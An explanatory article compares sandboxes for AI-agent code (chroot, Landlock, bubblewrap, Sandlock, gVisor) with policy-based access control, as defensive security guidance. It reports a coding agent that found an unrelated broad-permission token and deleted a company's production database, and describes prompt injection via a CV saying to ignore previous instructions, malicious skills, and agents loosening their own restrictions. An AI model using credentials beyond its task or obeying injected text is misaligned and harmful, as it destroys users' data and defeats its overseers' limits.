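# Isolating AI-agent code with gVisor, chroot and other sandboxes, compared with programmatic access control

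## Why code written by an AI agent is untrusted, and two ways to limit it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Many agents write code and run it within seconds, before anyone has read it. Such code is untrusted because nobody can be sure it is safe when a model wrote it, a stranger supplied it, or an attacker may have influenced it.

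Two kinds of control limit the harm an agent's code can do. Isolation runs the code in a sandbox, which restricts the parts of the machine and network it can reach. Sandboxes include chroot, a Unix facility that makes one directory look like the whole file system; gVisor, which gives the code a separate kernel; and small virtual machines. Programmatic access control checks each action the agent requests against written rules, such as a maximum refund, before the action happens. The software that does this is called a policy engine, and a cloud or agent platform can run it outside the agent's own code.

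### What happens when an agent runs code

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The runtime, which is the software around the model, builds a prompt from the user's request, stored notes and descriptions of the available tools. If the text the model returns contains a tool call, a structured request to use a function or service, the runtime parses and executes it, then appends the result to a transcript. The runtime sends the transcript back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

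Running code is one of these tools, and it is much more general than the others because a script can do nearly anything the machine allows. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, describes coding agents as executing arbitrary code by design. They have to run their code to see whether it works. Agents that do other jobs are also moving toward writing throwaway scripts. Command-line agents typically have the same permissions as the user who started them.

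A process is a running program with its own area of memory. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls files, memory, devices and the network. To open a file or a network connection, a process must make a system call, which is a request that the kernel grants or refuses. Pirch and colleagues give the example of the "read" call on Unix-like systems, which almost every attempt to read stored data must go through. A process can also start other processes, which normally inherit its permissions.

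A credential is a secret, such as a password or an API token, that a service accepts as proof of authority. Anyone who has a copy can usually use it. Network egress is traffic that leaves the machine, and an egress allowlist lists the only destinations that sandboxed code may contact. The host is the machine that the sandbox runs on and protects.

### Where the danger comes from

An AI agent can cause harm without an attacker. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for tests, when it had a problem with credentials. It searched for an API token and found one in an unrelated file, according to TechRadar's *'It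 took 9 seconds'*. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the token was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

A single call to Railway deleted the storage volume. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that Railway's interface required no confirmation and that the call also deleted the recent backups, which were on the same volume. A three-month-old backup survived. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for an explanation, the model generated a reply stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. All these accounts rely on Crane's own description, and a model's explanation of its conduct is weaker evidence than a log because it is also generated text. The reports of the token's excessive permissions, the missing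 confirmation and the location of the backups do not depend on that explanation.

A Russian trade-press report from July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), describes a similar case in which a newer model, Claude Opus 5, treated a production database as a test one; backups saved only part of the data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data-security products, and a count of cases does not by itself measure how often agents err.

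In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the hypothetical example of a recruiter's system that tells a model to score CVs. A candidate can attack it without access to the system by hiding text in a CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application.

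The title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely by using parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat user input as data rather than as commands. A language model has no such division, because it receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He recommends ways of making it harder, such as marking outside content as data, but warns against any product whose vendor claims to stop it. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that somebody with fewer privileges can trick into using its own privileges for them.

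Pirch and colleagues take the same position and design for a model that an attacker already controls. NVIDIA's team lists the places where a coding agent can encounter hostile text: repositories, pull requests, a project's change history, and the instruction files that agents load at the start of a session.

Like human programmers, agents also install packages and run scripts that strangers put on the internet, but often with nobody watching. The open-source agent OpenClaw, which appeared in November 2025, accepts "skills", bundles of instructions that may include programs. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offer over a million skills, and that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. Without deceiving the model, a malicious skill can overwrite a helper script, or change the list of directories in which the system looks for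 programs, so that a command the agent has always used starts the attacker's program instead. An attacker can also combine malicious code with prompt injection, for instance by injecting a sentence that leads an agent to install a hostile package.

### A support agent, step by step

For example, an online shop might use an AI agent for customer support. A customer writes that the shop overcharged her on several orders, and she uploads a spreadsheet. The agent has credentials for the customer database, the payment service and the mail server. It handles the complaint in five steps, each of which can go wrong in a different way.

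1. **It writes Python and runs it on the spreadsheet.** Faulty code may overwrite other files, fill the disk or never finish. A cell may contain a sentence meant for the model, for example an order to refund every purchase since January. If the credentials sit in the process's environment, the code can read them.
2. **It installs a package to open the file format.** Installing a package can run its author's code at once, with whatever permissions the agent has. A hostile package could copy the credentials and send them out. A misspelt name may fetch a different package from the one the agent needed.
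3. **It queries the customer database.** A careless query returns all customers and not just this one, and the extra rows then sit in the transcript, where later steps can leak them. With write access, the agent can also change or delete records, which is the PocketOS accident in miniature.
4. **It issues refunds.** The amount may be wrong, the order may belong to somebody else, or a retry after a slow response may pay twice. A refund that a spreadsheet cell demanded looks, to the payment service, exactly like an honest one.
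5. **It sends an email.** The message may go to the wrong person, or carry another customer's details to an address that an attacker supplied.

The first two steps do damage through system calls on the machine where the code runs. The damage from refunds and emails happens on other computers, which act on the request because it came with a valid credential.

### What a process can touch, and which actions may happen

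Isolation limits which files and network hosts a process can reach and how much memory it can use. Access control determines whether a particular action is allowed, such as refunding a specific order. The distinction is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described protection as an impenetrable wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. They noted that if a shared computer provides only walls, each user might as well have a private machine. A support agent behind such a wall could read the spreadsheet but couldn't act on it.

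Most useful work needs controlled access to things outside the sandbox, and the rules for that access can be elaborate. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a file that users may open only on weekdays between nine and four, data of which a user may see only the average, and a record that changes only if two people agree. Similarly, a shop's rule might allow refunds only up to 100 dollars, only on an order that belongs to the customer who wrote in, and only once per order.

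In practice the two controls overlap. NVIDIA's team treats three measures as mandatory for coding agents: no network connections except to known-good locations, no writing outside the agent's working directory, and no changes to the agent's configuration files. All three are access rules that a sandbox can enforce. A refund rule is different because it refers to orders and customers, whereas a kernel handles files, addresses and system calls. An allowlist can therefore permit traffic to the payment service, but it can't distinguish a refund of 10 dollars from one of 10,000.

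Access control depends on isolation in turn. Suppose the shop checks every refund the agent requests by tool call, but leaves the payment credential in a file that the agent's Python code can read. The code can then bypass the check by contacting the payment service directly. The refund rule holds only if isolation or careful handling of the credential blocks that route. At PocketOS, either kind of control might have been enough. A sandbox could have hidden the unrelated file that contained the token, or Railway could have required confirmation before deleting a volume.

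### Principles for the guard at the door

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles, and two of them underlie nearly every later argument about agents. Least privilege means that each program and user should work with only the permissions its job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it is as relevant to an agent that makes mistakes as to a hostile one. The support agent needs to read one customer's orders, so a credential that can delete the whole table breaks the principle even if no harm results.

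Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of shortcuts, especially reusing the result of an earlier check to save time. Similarly, the NVIDIA guidance says that the user should approve each action an agent takes outside its sandbox, and that a single approval covering many later runs is inadequate. However, it also warns that people who face constant requests get used to approving them without reading them.

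Under a third principle, fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse whatever nobody has expressly permitted. People soon complain about an error in a list of permissions, because it tends to block something legitimate, but in normal use they may not notice an error in a list of prohibitions, which tends to let something through.

These limits fail if the program they restrict can change them. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that validates every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs. Anderson's panel required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The panel then assessed a Honeywell computer of the time against these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory,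 but the operating system switched that check off while it worked on a program's behalf. This made the operating system part of the reference monitor, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify.

Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, and found that all four run the code that controls access to files at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. Some of the security guidance exists only as sentences in the prompt, which later text can override. The PocketOS agent also had written rules, and its later output listed the ones it had broken. NVIDIA's team bans changes to configuration files for a similar reason. Some of these files list the commands the agent may run, and others define commands that start automatically, often outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit them can loosen its own restrictions.

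Everyone cited here wants limits that hold whatever the model outputs, but they emphasize different ones. NVIDIA's team emphasizes limits enforced by the operating system. It argues that a check on tool calls covers the command that starts a script but not what the script then does, so attackers can reach a forbidden tool through a permitted one. David C emphasizes fixed, non-AI limits on what the whole system can do, and passes on a rule of thumb from Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A support agent reading a customer's spreadsheet could then do only what the customer could do, so it couldn't approve her refund.

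An organization should probably use both controls. It still has to decide which one to rely on when the other fails, and whether its own developers or the platform hosting the agent should run that control.

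## The case for restricting code on the host's own kernel: chroot and its successors

One way to isolate an agent's code is to run it on the host's kernel and have the kernel block some of its system calls. This requires no second operating system. The code starts quickly and works directly on the user's files, which suits a coding agent. The oldest tool of this kind is chroot, a Unix system call from 1979, and most of what later tools added was meant to close its gaps.

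### What chroot hides and what it leaves open

Every Unix process has a root directory, where the kernel starts looking up any path that begins with a slash. Normally this is the top of the file system, but chroot changes it to another directory. Suppose an administrator copies a Python interpreter, its libraries and the shop customer's spreadsheet into `/srv/job`, and makes that the root for the support agent's script. When the script opens `/orders.csv`, the kernel opens `/srv/job/orders.csv`. The script cannot name the administrator's home directory, because no path from the new root leads there. Any process the script starts has the same root.

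Chroot changes nothing else. The script can still connect to the network and send the spreadsheet to anyone. It can stop other processes running under the same user account, use up the machine's memory or fill its disk. It can also make the same system calls as before, so an attacker has just as much kernel code to search for bugs. Files that were already open stay open, even if they are outside the new root.

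According to the Linux manual page *chroot(2)*, chroot is "not intended to be used for any kind of security purpose". It changes only one part of how the kernel resolves paths. Only a privileged process may call it, and a process that keeps its privileges afterwards can leave the new root. An unprivileged attacker may also escape if someone moves a folder out of the new root's directory tree, so operators who rely on chroot must prevent such moves. The call is still useful for building and testing software, where the program inside isn't trying to escape.

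### Closing the gaps

FreeBSD, another Unix system, extended chroot into a stronger facility called jail in 2000. Linux developers instead added several separate mechanisms, and a sandbox can use any combination of them.

Namespaces restrict what a process can see. Each one gives a group of processes its own version of a resource the whole machine normally shares. In a new process namespace, a program sees only the processes that started there. In a new network namespace, it has its own network interfaces, possibly with no connection to the outside. A mount namespace gives it a separate view of the file system. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, gives a minimal example command in its sandbox announcement. The command mounts the host's files read-only in a new namespace and runs `echo` there. Without the mount, it would fail because the namespace wouldn't contain the `echo`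 program.

Creating most namespaces requires administrator rights, which few developers want to give an agent. User namespaces avoid this by giving an ordinary user's process an administrator's powers over that namespace only. But user namespaces also let ordinary programs reach kernel code that only administrators could reach before. The Zed editor's documentation, *Sandboxing*, notes that attackers have used this feature and that Ubuntu has restricted it since version 23.10. On some Ubuntu versions, a developer therefore has to install a security profile before the sandbox will start.

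Control groups, or cgroups, let the kernel track and limit how much memory and processor time a group of processes uses, and how many processes it contains. If the support agent's script never finishes or keeps allocating memory, these limits keep the rest of the machine usable.

Seccomp restricts system calls with a filter that a process installs and the kernel runs on each call the process makes. The filter can allow or refuse a call based on its number and raw arguments. However, when a program opens a file, the raw argument is only the memory address of the path, and the filter can't read the path stored there. It can therefore block all file opening or all networking, but not access to one particular file. A later addition, user notification, lets the kernel pause a call while another process decides how to handle it.

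Landlock lets an ordinary process give the kernel a list of the directories it may read or write, and the kernel applies the list to that process and its children. According to *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a sandbox of the same name, Landlock's first version covered files, the fourth added TCP ports, and the sixth added limits on signals and on one kind of local connection between programs. Landlock can't filter connections by host, so it can permit connections on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, but can't limit them to one company's server. It also doesn't cover UDP, the other main protocol for sending data.

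Apple's equivalent is Seatbelt. On macOS, `sandbox-exec` starts a command under a profile that lists what the command may do. Zed's profile also restricts access to macOS system services. Sandboxed commands can reach the services that development tools need, but not those that could start a program outside the sandbox, read the clipboard or record sound.

Docker and similar tools build containers by combining several Linux mechanisms (namespaces, cgroups and a seccomp filter) with an image, a packaged file system that the program uses as its own. To run the support agent's script, Docker lays a writable directory over the image, creates the namespaces, sets the resource limits, installs the filter and starts Python. The script can then access only its own files and processes and a limited amount of memory. This closes most of chroot's gaps, but Docker's normal setup still lets the script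 connect to any address on the internet, and every system call that the filter permits still runs in the host's kernel.

Many agents don't need a whole image, because they run short commands on a project that is already on the machine. They often use bubblewrap, a small Linux tool that runs a single command in new namespaces without administrator rights.

### The sandboxes built into coding agents

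Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Zed's agent all come with a sandbox of this kind. The table lists their main defaults, as given in Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Zed's two texts. The Codex column describes the version that runs on the user's own computer.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Zed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On without the user's action | No | Yes | Yes, since release 1.14 |
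| Where commands may write | Working directory, a temporary directory, and any directory the user adds | The workspace, including temporary directories | Open project directories and a temporary location |
| Network | No domain until someone approves it | Off | No host until the user approves it |
| Read-only even inside the project | Agent settings, shell start-up files, Git hooks and configuration | The `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` directories | Git metadata |
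| Mechanism on Linux | Bubblewrap | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Bubblewrap |
| Mechanism on macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |

The policy matters more than the Linux mechanism that enforces it. In November 2025, Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). OpenAI has since moved to bubblewrap, but the policy is much the same. Commands can write only in approved directories and have no network access unless somebody turns it on.

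The read-only entries implement the NVIDIA team's ban on changing configuration files. A Git hook, for instance, is a script that Git runs automatically at events such as a commit. If a sandboxed command could write one, the hook would later run outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions. Zed won't let a sandboxed command write to Git's files even if the user approves writing everywhere else.

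Reading is much less restricted. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox and in Zed's can read nearly the whole computer. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, an older version of the Claude Code documentation, notes that this includes the files where developers usually keep Amazon cloud credentials and SSH keys, unless the user blocks them. Preventing theft therefore depends on the network limit, because code that can read a key can't send it anywhere without a connection. Anthropic points out that the network limit also depends on restricting writes, because code that can write anywhere could alter system files to gain network access.

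These defaults might not have protected PocketOS. They allow such wide reading that the agent could probably have read the file that held the token. It would then have needed approval to contact the cloud provider, but a developer who deploys there may well have approved that host already.

On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a network namespace with no outside connection. Traffic can leave only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested host name against a list. Tools that don't use the proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect even to approved hosts. By default the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, and it relies on the host name the sandboxed program supplies. Anthropic therefore warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let code send data out.

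The same proxy can also hide credentials from the code, through an option called masking. The command receives only a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real credential into requests to hosts the user has chosen. If the support agent installed a hostile package, the package could steal only the placeholder, which is useless elsewhere. But it could still send those hosts any request that the real credential allows. Masking also requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, a feature that Anthropic labels experimental.

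#### When the agent asks for more

A task often needs something the sandbox forbids, such as a package from an unfamiliar server. Zed then shows the user the agent's request and its stated reason. The user can allow one host or one directory, or let the command run without the sandbox. The permission can last for that action, for the rest of the conversation, or indefinitely. Codex also asks the user by default, but the user can have a second AI model review requests instead. That model reviews only actions that already need approval and refuses those it rates as critical risks. Codex also blocks the action if the review itself fails. In its own work, OpenAI lets Codex contact expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

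When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model can ask to run it again outside. In the ordinary modes, the user sees a prompt. In auto mode, a separate model judges the command, and in a mode that skips permission checks, the command runs automatically. If the user has a rule allowing a command, that rule also allows it to run outside the sandbox. An administrator can turn off these retries.

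These sandboxes are meant to reduce the number of approvals, because commands that stay inside the sandbox can run without one. This should make people less likely to approve requests without reading them, a habit the NVIDIA team warned about. However, the remaining prompts are the risky ones, and for those the boundary depends on a person's or a model's judgement.

Two of these products also depart from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing. Zed may do the same if bubblewrap is unavailable, though it shows a warning.

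The sandboxes cover only some of what the agent does. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, while the built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. Zed's sandbox covers its terminal and its tool for fetching web pages. Zed also warns that an agent can write a harmful build script that runs with full permissions when the developer next builds the project from an ordinary terminal.

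OpenAI's cloud version of Codex changes permissions during a task. A setup phase has network access and any secrets the user has configured, so it can install what the project needs. The system then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled network access.

### Sandlock: fixed rules, decisions at run time, and separate stages

Sandlock makes this kind of change possible for individual commands on a developer's own machine. Cong Wang, one of its two authors, works at Multikernel Technologies, which makes Sandlock.

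Wang and Zheng observe that someone has to write a fixed policy before the agent decides what to run. Installing packages requires the network, for example, but running the tests afterwards may not. A policy that covers both steps has to leave the network open during the tests. The safe choice may also depend on a detail known only when the program runs, such as the address it tries to contact.

Sandlock therefore divides the rules into two groups. If a rule can be settled before the program starts, such as which directories the program may read, Sandlock gives it to Landlock or a seccomp filter, and the kernel enforces it alone. If a rule depends on what happens at run time, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox. When neither the kernel nor the supervisor can check an operation safely, Sandlock refuses it. Sandlock refuses to run on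 kernels older than Linux 6.12, which lack some of the Landlock rules it requires.

#### One command, step by step

Wang and Zheng give the example of a two-stage command, `cat /opt/data/secret.csv | tr a-z A-Z`, in which `cat` reads a file and `tr` turns its text into capitals. The `tr` stage may read only the system's program directories, while the `cat` stage may also read `/opt/data`.

1. Sandlock creates a separate process for each stage and joins them with a pipe, a channel that carries the output of the first to the second.
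2. It applies each stage's Landlock rules and then its seccomp filter. Neither program starts until the supervisor is ready, so no untrusted code runs before the limits are in place.
3. The first program, `cat`, asks to open the file. The path lies within `/opt/data`, so the kernel allows it without consulting the supervisor.
4. The text passes through the pipe, and `tr` converts it to capitals.
5. If an attacker has taken control of `tr` and it tries to open a file in `/opt/data`, the kernel refuses.

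The attacker would still have whatever text `cat` had sent, because that text is in the second program's memory, but the separation protects the other files in the directory.

Suppose a third stage sends the result to a web service. Its program makes a system call to connect to an address, and the kernel pauses the call. The supervisor copies the address from the program's memory and checks the copy against the list of permitted destinations. If the address is listed, the supervisor uses its copy to make the connection itself, and the program continues with an open connection.

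The supervisor can't simply approve the call and let the kernel continue, because the kernel would then read the address from the program's memory again. Another part of the program could replace the approved address after the check but before that second read (a time-of-check to time-of-use error).

The supervisor can also send web traffic through a local proxy that checks each request's type, host and path. The shop could then let the script look up orders on its payment service but block the path that issues refunds. This control is close to the access rules in the first section. But the proxy checks only request headers, so it couldn't limit the size of a refund if the amount is in the body. For encrypted traffic, the user must first make the sandboxed program trust a certificate from Sandlock.

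#### Splitting a task and changing its permissions

Wang and Zheng designed the stages partly with prompt injection in mind. They cite Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can follow a hidden instruction to collect secrets and send them out. A single sandbox often can't prevent this, because a legitimate task may need all three. Separate stages can prevent it by keeping private data away from the network. For example, the stage that reads a customer's spreadsheet might have no network access, and the spreadsheet would not be available to the stage that does.

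This works only if the author divides the task well. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock enforces the division it is given but can't check whether that division makes sense. Sandlock also limits only what each stage can do, not what passes between stages. A hijacked first stage could pass misleading text to the second, which might then use its own legitimate permissions to do harm. In the support example, the spreadsheet stage could report a false overcharge, and a later stage could refund it.

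Sandlock can also change the rules while a program is running. The developer writes a short function that Sandlock calls at certain events, such as the start of a new program, and the function can tighten the rules from then on. For example, it might cut off the network when package installation ends and the tests begin. Wang and Zheng treat the new program's name only as a signal, since hostile code can easily rename a tool.

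The supervisor also redirects the program's file writes to a separate area, so the developer can inspect the changes before keeping or discarding them. This would help if an agent deleted half a project, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because Sandlock can't reverse a request already sent over the network.

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, including reading a forbidden file, contacting an unlisted host and starting too many processes, and each gave the expected result. This confirms that the rules work as written in simple cases. The checks were the developers' own, though, and none was an attempt by a skilled attacker to break out.

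Sandlock's limits on memory and processes are a weaker part of its design. It doesn't use cgroups, so its supervisor estimates memory use from the program's requests. Wang and Zheng consider this enough for buggy code, but they recommend cgroups against an attacker trying to exhaust the machine's resources.

### The argument for paths and hosts over hardware isolation

Multikernel argues for this approach on the grounds that a developer's machine mainly needs rules about files and network destinations. Wang and Zheng list four accidents and attacks: a command that deletes the wrong directory, a program that reads an SSH key, a connection to an attacker's server, and a script that runs straight from the internet. All four can happen through ordinary system calls that somebody failed to forbid, without any flaw in the kernel.

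A small virtual machine doesn't remove these risks by itself. If it contains the developer's real project and has an open network connection, code inside can still delete the project or send it to a stranger. Wang and Zheng argue that containers and microVMs suit companies that run services for many customers. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, which makes the images and longer start-up a burden. According to their comparison, Sandlock supports rules on individual web requests, which Docker, gVisor and Firecracker do not.

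Multikernel has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the comparison favours its product by judging each alternative on its own. Bubblewrap, for instance, has no list of permitted network hosts, but Claude Code and Zed add a proxy that supplies one. An operator could put a similar proxy in front of a virtual machine. Hardware isolation can therefore be combined with rules about network hosts, and the argument shows only that it can't replace them.

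Another advantage of a virtual machine is that it starts without any of the developer's files, so somebody has to add the ones the agent needs. Claude Code's sandbox starts with nearly everything readable, so the user has to remember what to hide. Sandlock avoids this weakness by blocking any directory the policy doesn't list.

Multikernel's case is strongest when an agent has to work on the developer's own files and the most likely harm comes from a mistake or a hidden instruction. An agent that repairs a program needs the source code, the build tools and often the package server. Precise limits on its access to these may prevent more damage than a stronger sandbox that leaves them all available to it.

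### What one kernel bug can undo

All the Linux mechanisms described here are part of the kernel. If one permitted system call has a bug that lets a program run its own code inside the kernel, the program can switch off the Landlock rules, leave its namespaces and ignore its cgroup limits, however carefully the operator wrote the policy. Linux is also many times larger than the operating system that Anderson's panel thought too large to verify.

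A sandbox can reduce this risk but not remove it. A seccomp filter blocks calls that the program doesn't need, so an attacker can't use the bugs in them. User namespaces increase the risk because they expose more of the kernel to ordinary programs. Sandlock doesn't need user namespaces, which is an advantage over tools based on bubblewrap. Zed won't use versions of bubblewrap that run with administrator rights, because an AI model may have influenced some of the instructions bubblewrap receives.

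Wang and Zheng answer the objection by limiting what they claim. They assume that the host kernel is sound. Their threat model, the list of attacks that Sandlock is supposed to stop, excludes kernel bugs, attackers who already have administrator rights, and attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. It also excludes side channels, in which a program learns secrets indirectly, for instance from how long an operation takes. Zed has a more ambitious goal, a sandbox that a determined attacker can't break even with full control of the project's files. But it also acknowledges that operating systems have had bugs in their security features.

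The exclusion is reasonable for a single developer's laptop. Someone who can hide instructions in a web page may not have an unknown kernel bug to exploit, and the agent at PocketOS needed only a valid token. The exclusion is much harder to accept when a company runs code from many strangers on one machine, because one successful attack could expose every customer's data. Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a microVM for that case.

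## The case for a separate kernel: gVisor and microVMs

A single bug in the host's kernel can defeat all the restrictions described so far. The project description of Google's gVisor sandbox concludes that "Containers are not a sandbox." A separate-kernel sandbox gives the code its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to reach the host.

gVisor does this in software, with a program that imitates the Linux kernel. A microVM, which is a virtual machine stripped to a few devices so that it starts quickly, runs a real Linux kernel and uses the processor's virtualization features to keep it away from the host.

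### The Sentry, gVisor's imitation of Linux

The Sentry is the part of gVisor that handles the untrusted program's system calls. It behaves like the Linux kernel to that program, but the host runs it as an ordinary process. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, the Sentry reimplements Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems, network code and process handling from scratch. Its developers wrote it in Go, which, unlike the C used for most of Linux, prevents most errors in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't.

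If the support agent's script calls `getpid` to get its process number, gVisor intercepts the call, and the Sentry looks up the number in its own table of the sandbox's processes. The host's kernel never runs `getpid`, and an administrator who lists the host's processes won't see the script.

Other calls need some help from the host. If one process in the sandbox is waiting for data from another, the Sentry may call the host's kernel to pause and wake its own threads, but it never forwards the script's call. gVisor's *Security Model* states that no call is passed straight through to the host, so sandboxed programs can use only the Linux features that the developers have rebuilt in the Sentry.

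A bug in Linux's version of a system call is unlikely to exist in the Sentry's version too, because the developers wrote the Sentry's code separately. To exploit Dirty Cow, a well-known Linux bug, an attacker opened a particular system file or made a particular debugging call, then used several threads to win a race in the kernel's memory code and gain control of memory that belonged to the system. Inside gVisor, the same steps would run against the Sentry's code instead.

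#### Files and the network

The Sentry gets its files from a second process, the Gofer, which runs outside the sandbox. gVisor (2023) explains that Google first needed the Gofer for remote file systems, which require keys. Because the Sentry runs so close to untrusted code, its designers assumed an attacker might take it over and kept the keys in the Gofer.

In the original design, the Gofer also handled every local file operation, which was slow. Since 2023 the default has been a faster mode called directfs. At start-up, the Gofer opens the directories that the container may use and gives the Sentry a file descriptor (a number that refers to an open file or directory) for each. The Sentry can then open files beneath those directories itself. It can't access anything above them, and its own filter prevents it from following symbolic links, which point to other paths.

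Directfs makes file access faster but less secure. The Sentry's filter now permits file-opening calls that it used to block, and the Sentry holds privileges that override ordinary file permissions. gVisor's developers acknowledge that directfs makes gVisor more dependent on Linux's own file isolation mechanisms, such as mount namespaces. By default, then, gVisor partly relies on the same kernel features as an ordinary container to isolate files. An operator can turn directfs off, and gVisor's *Filesystem* guide says that this increases security but slows file access.

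By default, gVisor also redirects changes to the container's root file system into a separate layer, leaving the original files unchanged. This layer doesn't cover directories that the operator shares from the host, such as a project the agent is working on.

The Sentry handles network traffic with its own network stack, netstack. As gVisor's *Networking Guide* describes, the Sentry can't open ordinary connections on the host. It starts with one socket for raw packets, which netstack builds and interprets, so the script's connections don't use the host's TCP code. An operator can switch to the host's network code for speed, but that gives up this protection. gVisor doesn't restrict which destinations the script can reach in either case. Its developers leave that to network rules outside the sandbox, so an egress allowlist must come from another tool.

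#### How gVisor catches system calls

By default, gVisor intercepts calls with a method called systrap. The sandboxes in the previous section use seccomp to refuse calls, while systrap uses it to make the host's kernel stop a call and send the calling thread a signal that hands control to gVisor. gVisor can also use KVM, the part of Linux that controls the processor's virtualization features. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM on physical machines and systrap inside virtual machines. An older method, based on the debugging facility ptrace, was the default until mid-2023, but it was slow and the developers no longer support it.

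With any of these methods, the script's call never continues into the host's kernel, so gVisor avoids the time-of-check to time-of-use error that Sandlock's supervisor has to guard against.

#### The filter on the Sentry

gVisor's developers assume that the Sentry has bugs, so they also put the Sentry in a sandbox, built from the host-kernel tools that the previous section described. A seccomp filter blocks the calls that start a new program or connect to a network address. Namespaces hide the host's files from the Sentry, and it runs with few privileges. The script can still start programs and make connections, because the Sentry does this work in its own code.

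This filter only has to suit the Sentry, whose needs are known in advance, while an ordinary container's filter has to suit the program in the sandbox. gVisor's developers also keep any Go code that bypasses the language's memory checks in specially named files, where reviewers can find it, and they continuously test the Sentry with automatically generated input.

### Opening one file, in a container and in gVisor

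When the script opens `/orders.csv` in an ordinary container, it makes the system call `openat`. Greptile's *Sandboxing agents at the kernel level* shows that even a simple command that prints a file makes this call. The processor switches from the script to the host's kernel, which runs the container's seccomp filter. The filter permits `openat` because few programs could work without it. The kernel then looks up the path in the container's mount namespace, checks the file's permissions, runs the code for that type of file system and returns a file descriptor.

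All of this happens in the host's kernel, which has full control of the machine. An attacker needs only one exploitable bug in that code, or in the code behind any other call the filter permits.

In gVisor's default configuration, the same request takes a longer route:

1. The script makes the same `openat` call. The host's kernel doesn't carry it out and signals the script's thread instead.
2. The signal hands control to gVisor. The Sentry reads the path and looks it up in its own record of the file tree.
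3. If the file exists only inside the Sentry, as the files describing the sandbox's processes do, the Sentry answers without the host. For `/orders.csv`, it makes an `openat` call of its own, starting from a directory that the Gofer gave it.
4. The host's kernel checks this call against the Sentry's filter and opens the file.
5. The Sentry keeps the host's file descriptor and gives the script a number from its own table. When the script reads the file, that request also goes through the Sentry.

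To reach the host from inside the sandbox, an attacker must first find a bug that lets the script run code inside the Sentry, a process that can't start programs or open connections and can reach only the container's files. The attacker would then need a second bug, in the part of the host's kernel that the Sentry's filter leaves open. gVisor's introduction stresses that the two kernels share no code, so one bug is unlikely to work against both.

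A few attacks need only one bug, because the script's ordinary instructions run directly on the processor and the host's kernel still handles some of the resulting events, including the signals that systrap depends on. gVisor's developers mention a flaw called POPSS that an attacker could exploit just by running code, without making any particular system call. It also affected Xen, a system for running virtual machines, so a virtual machine would not necessarily have helped.

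### Why some programs run slowly or fail

gVisor doesn't slow a program's arithmetic, because the processor executes those instructions directly. System calls take longer. Each one has to leave the program and pass through the Sentry, and some then need a further call to the host. In figures that gVisor (2021) published, even the KVM method made a trivial call more than ten times slower than on plain Linux.

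gVisor's *Performance Guide* separates this structural cost, which follows from the design, from the cost of code that is simply less polished than Linux's and may improve. The guide uses the database Redis as a hard case. Redis reads a short request from the network, does very little work and writes a reply, so system calls take up much of its time. A program that trains a neural network spends nearly all its time computing and hardly slows down.

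Some of an agent's tasks, such as totalling the columns of a customer's spreadsheet, are mostly computing. Others, such as installing a package or building a large project, may open thousands of small files and probably slow down more.

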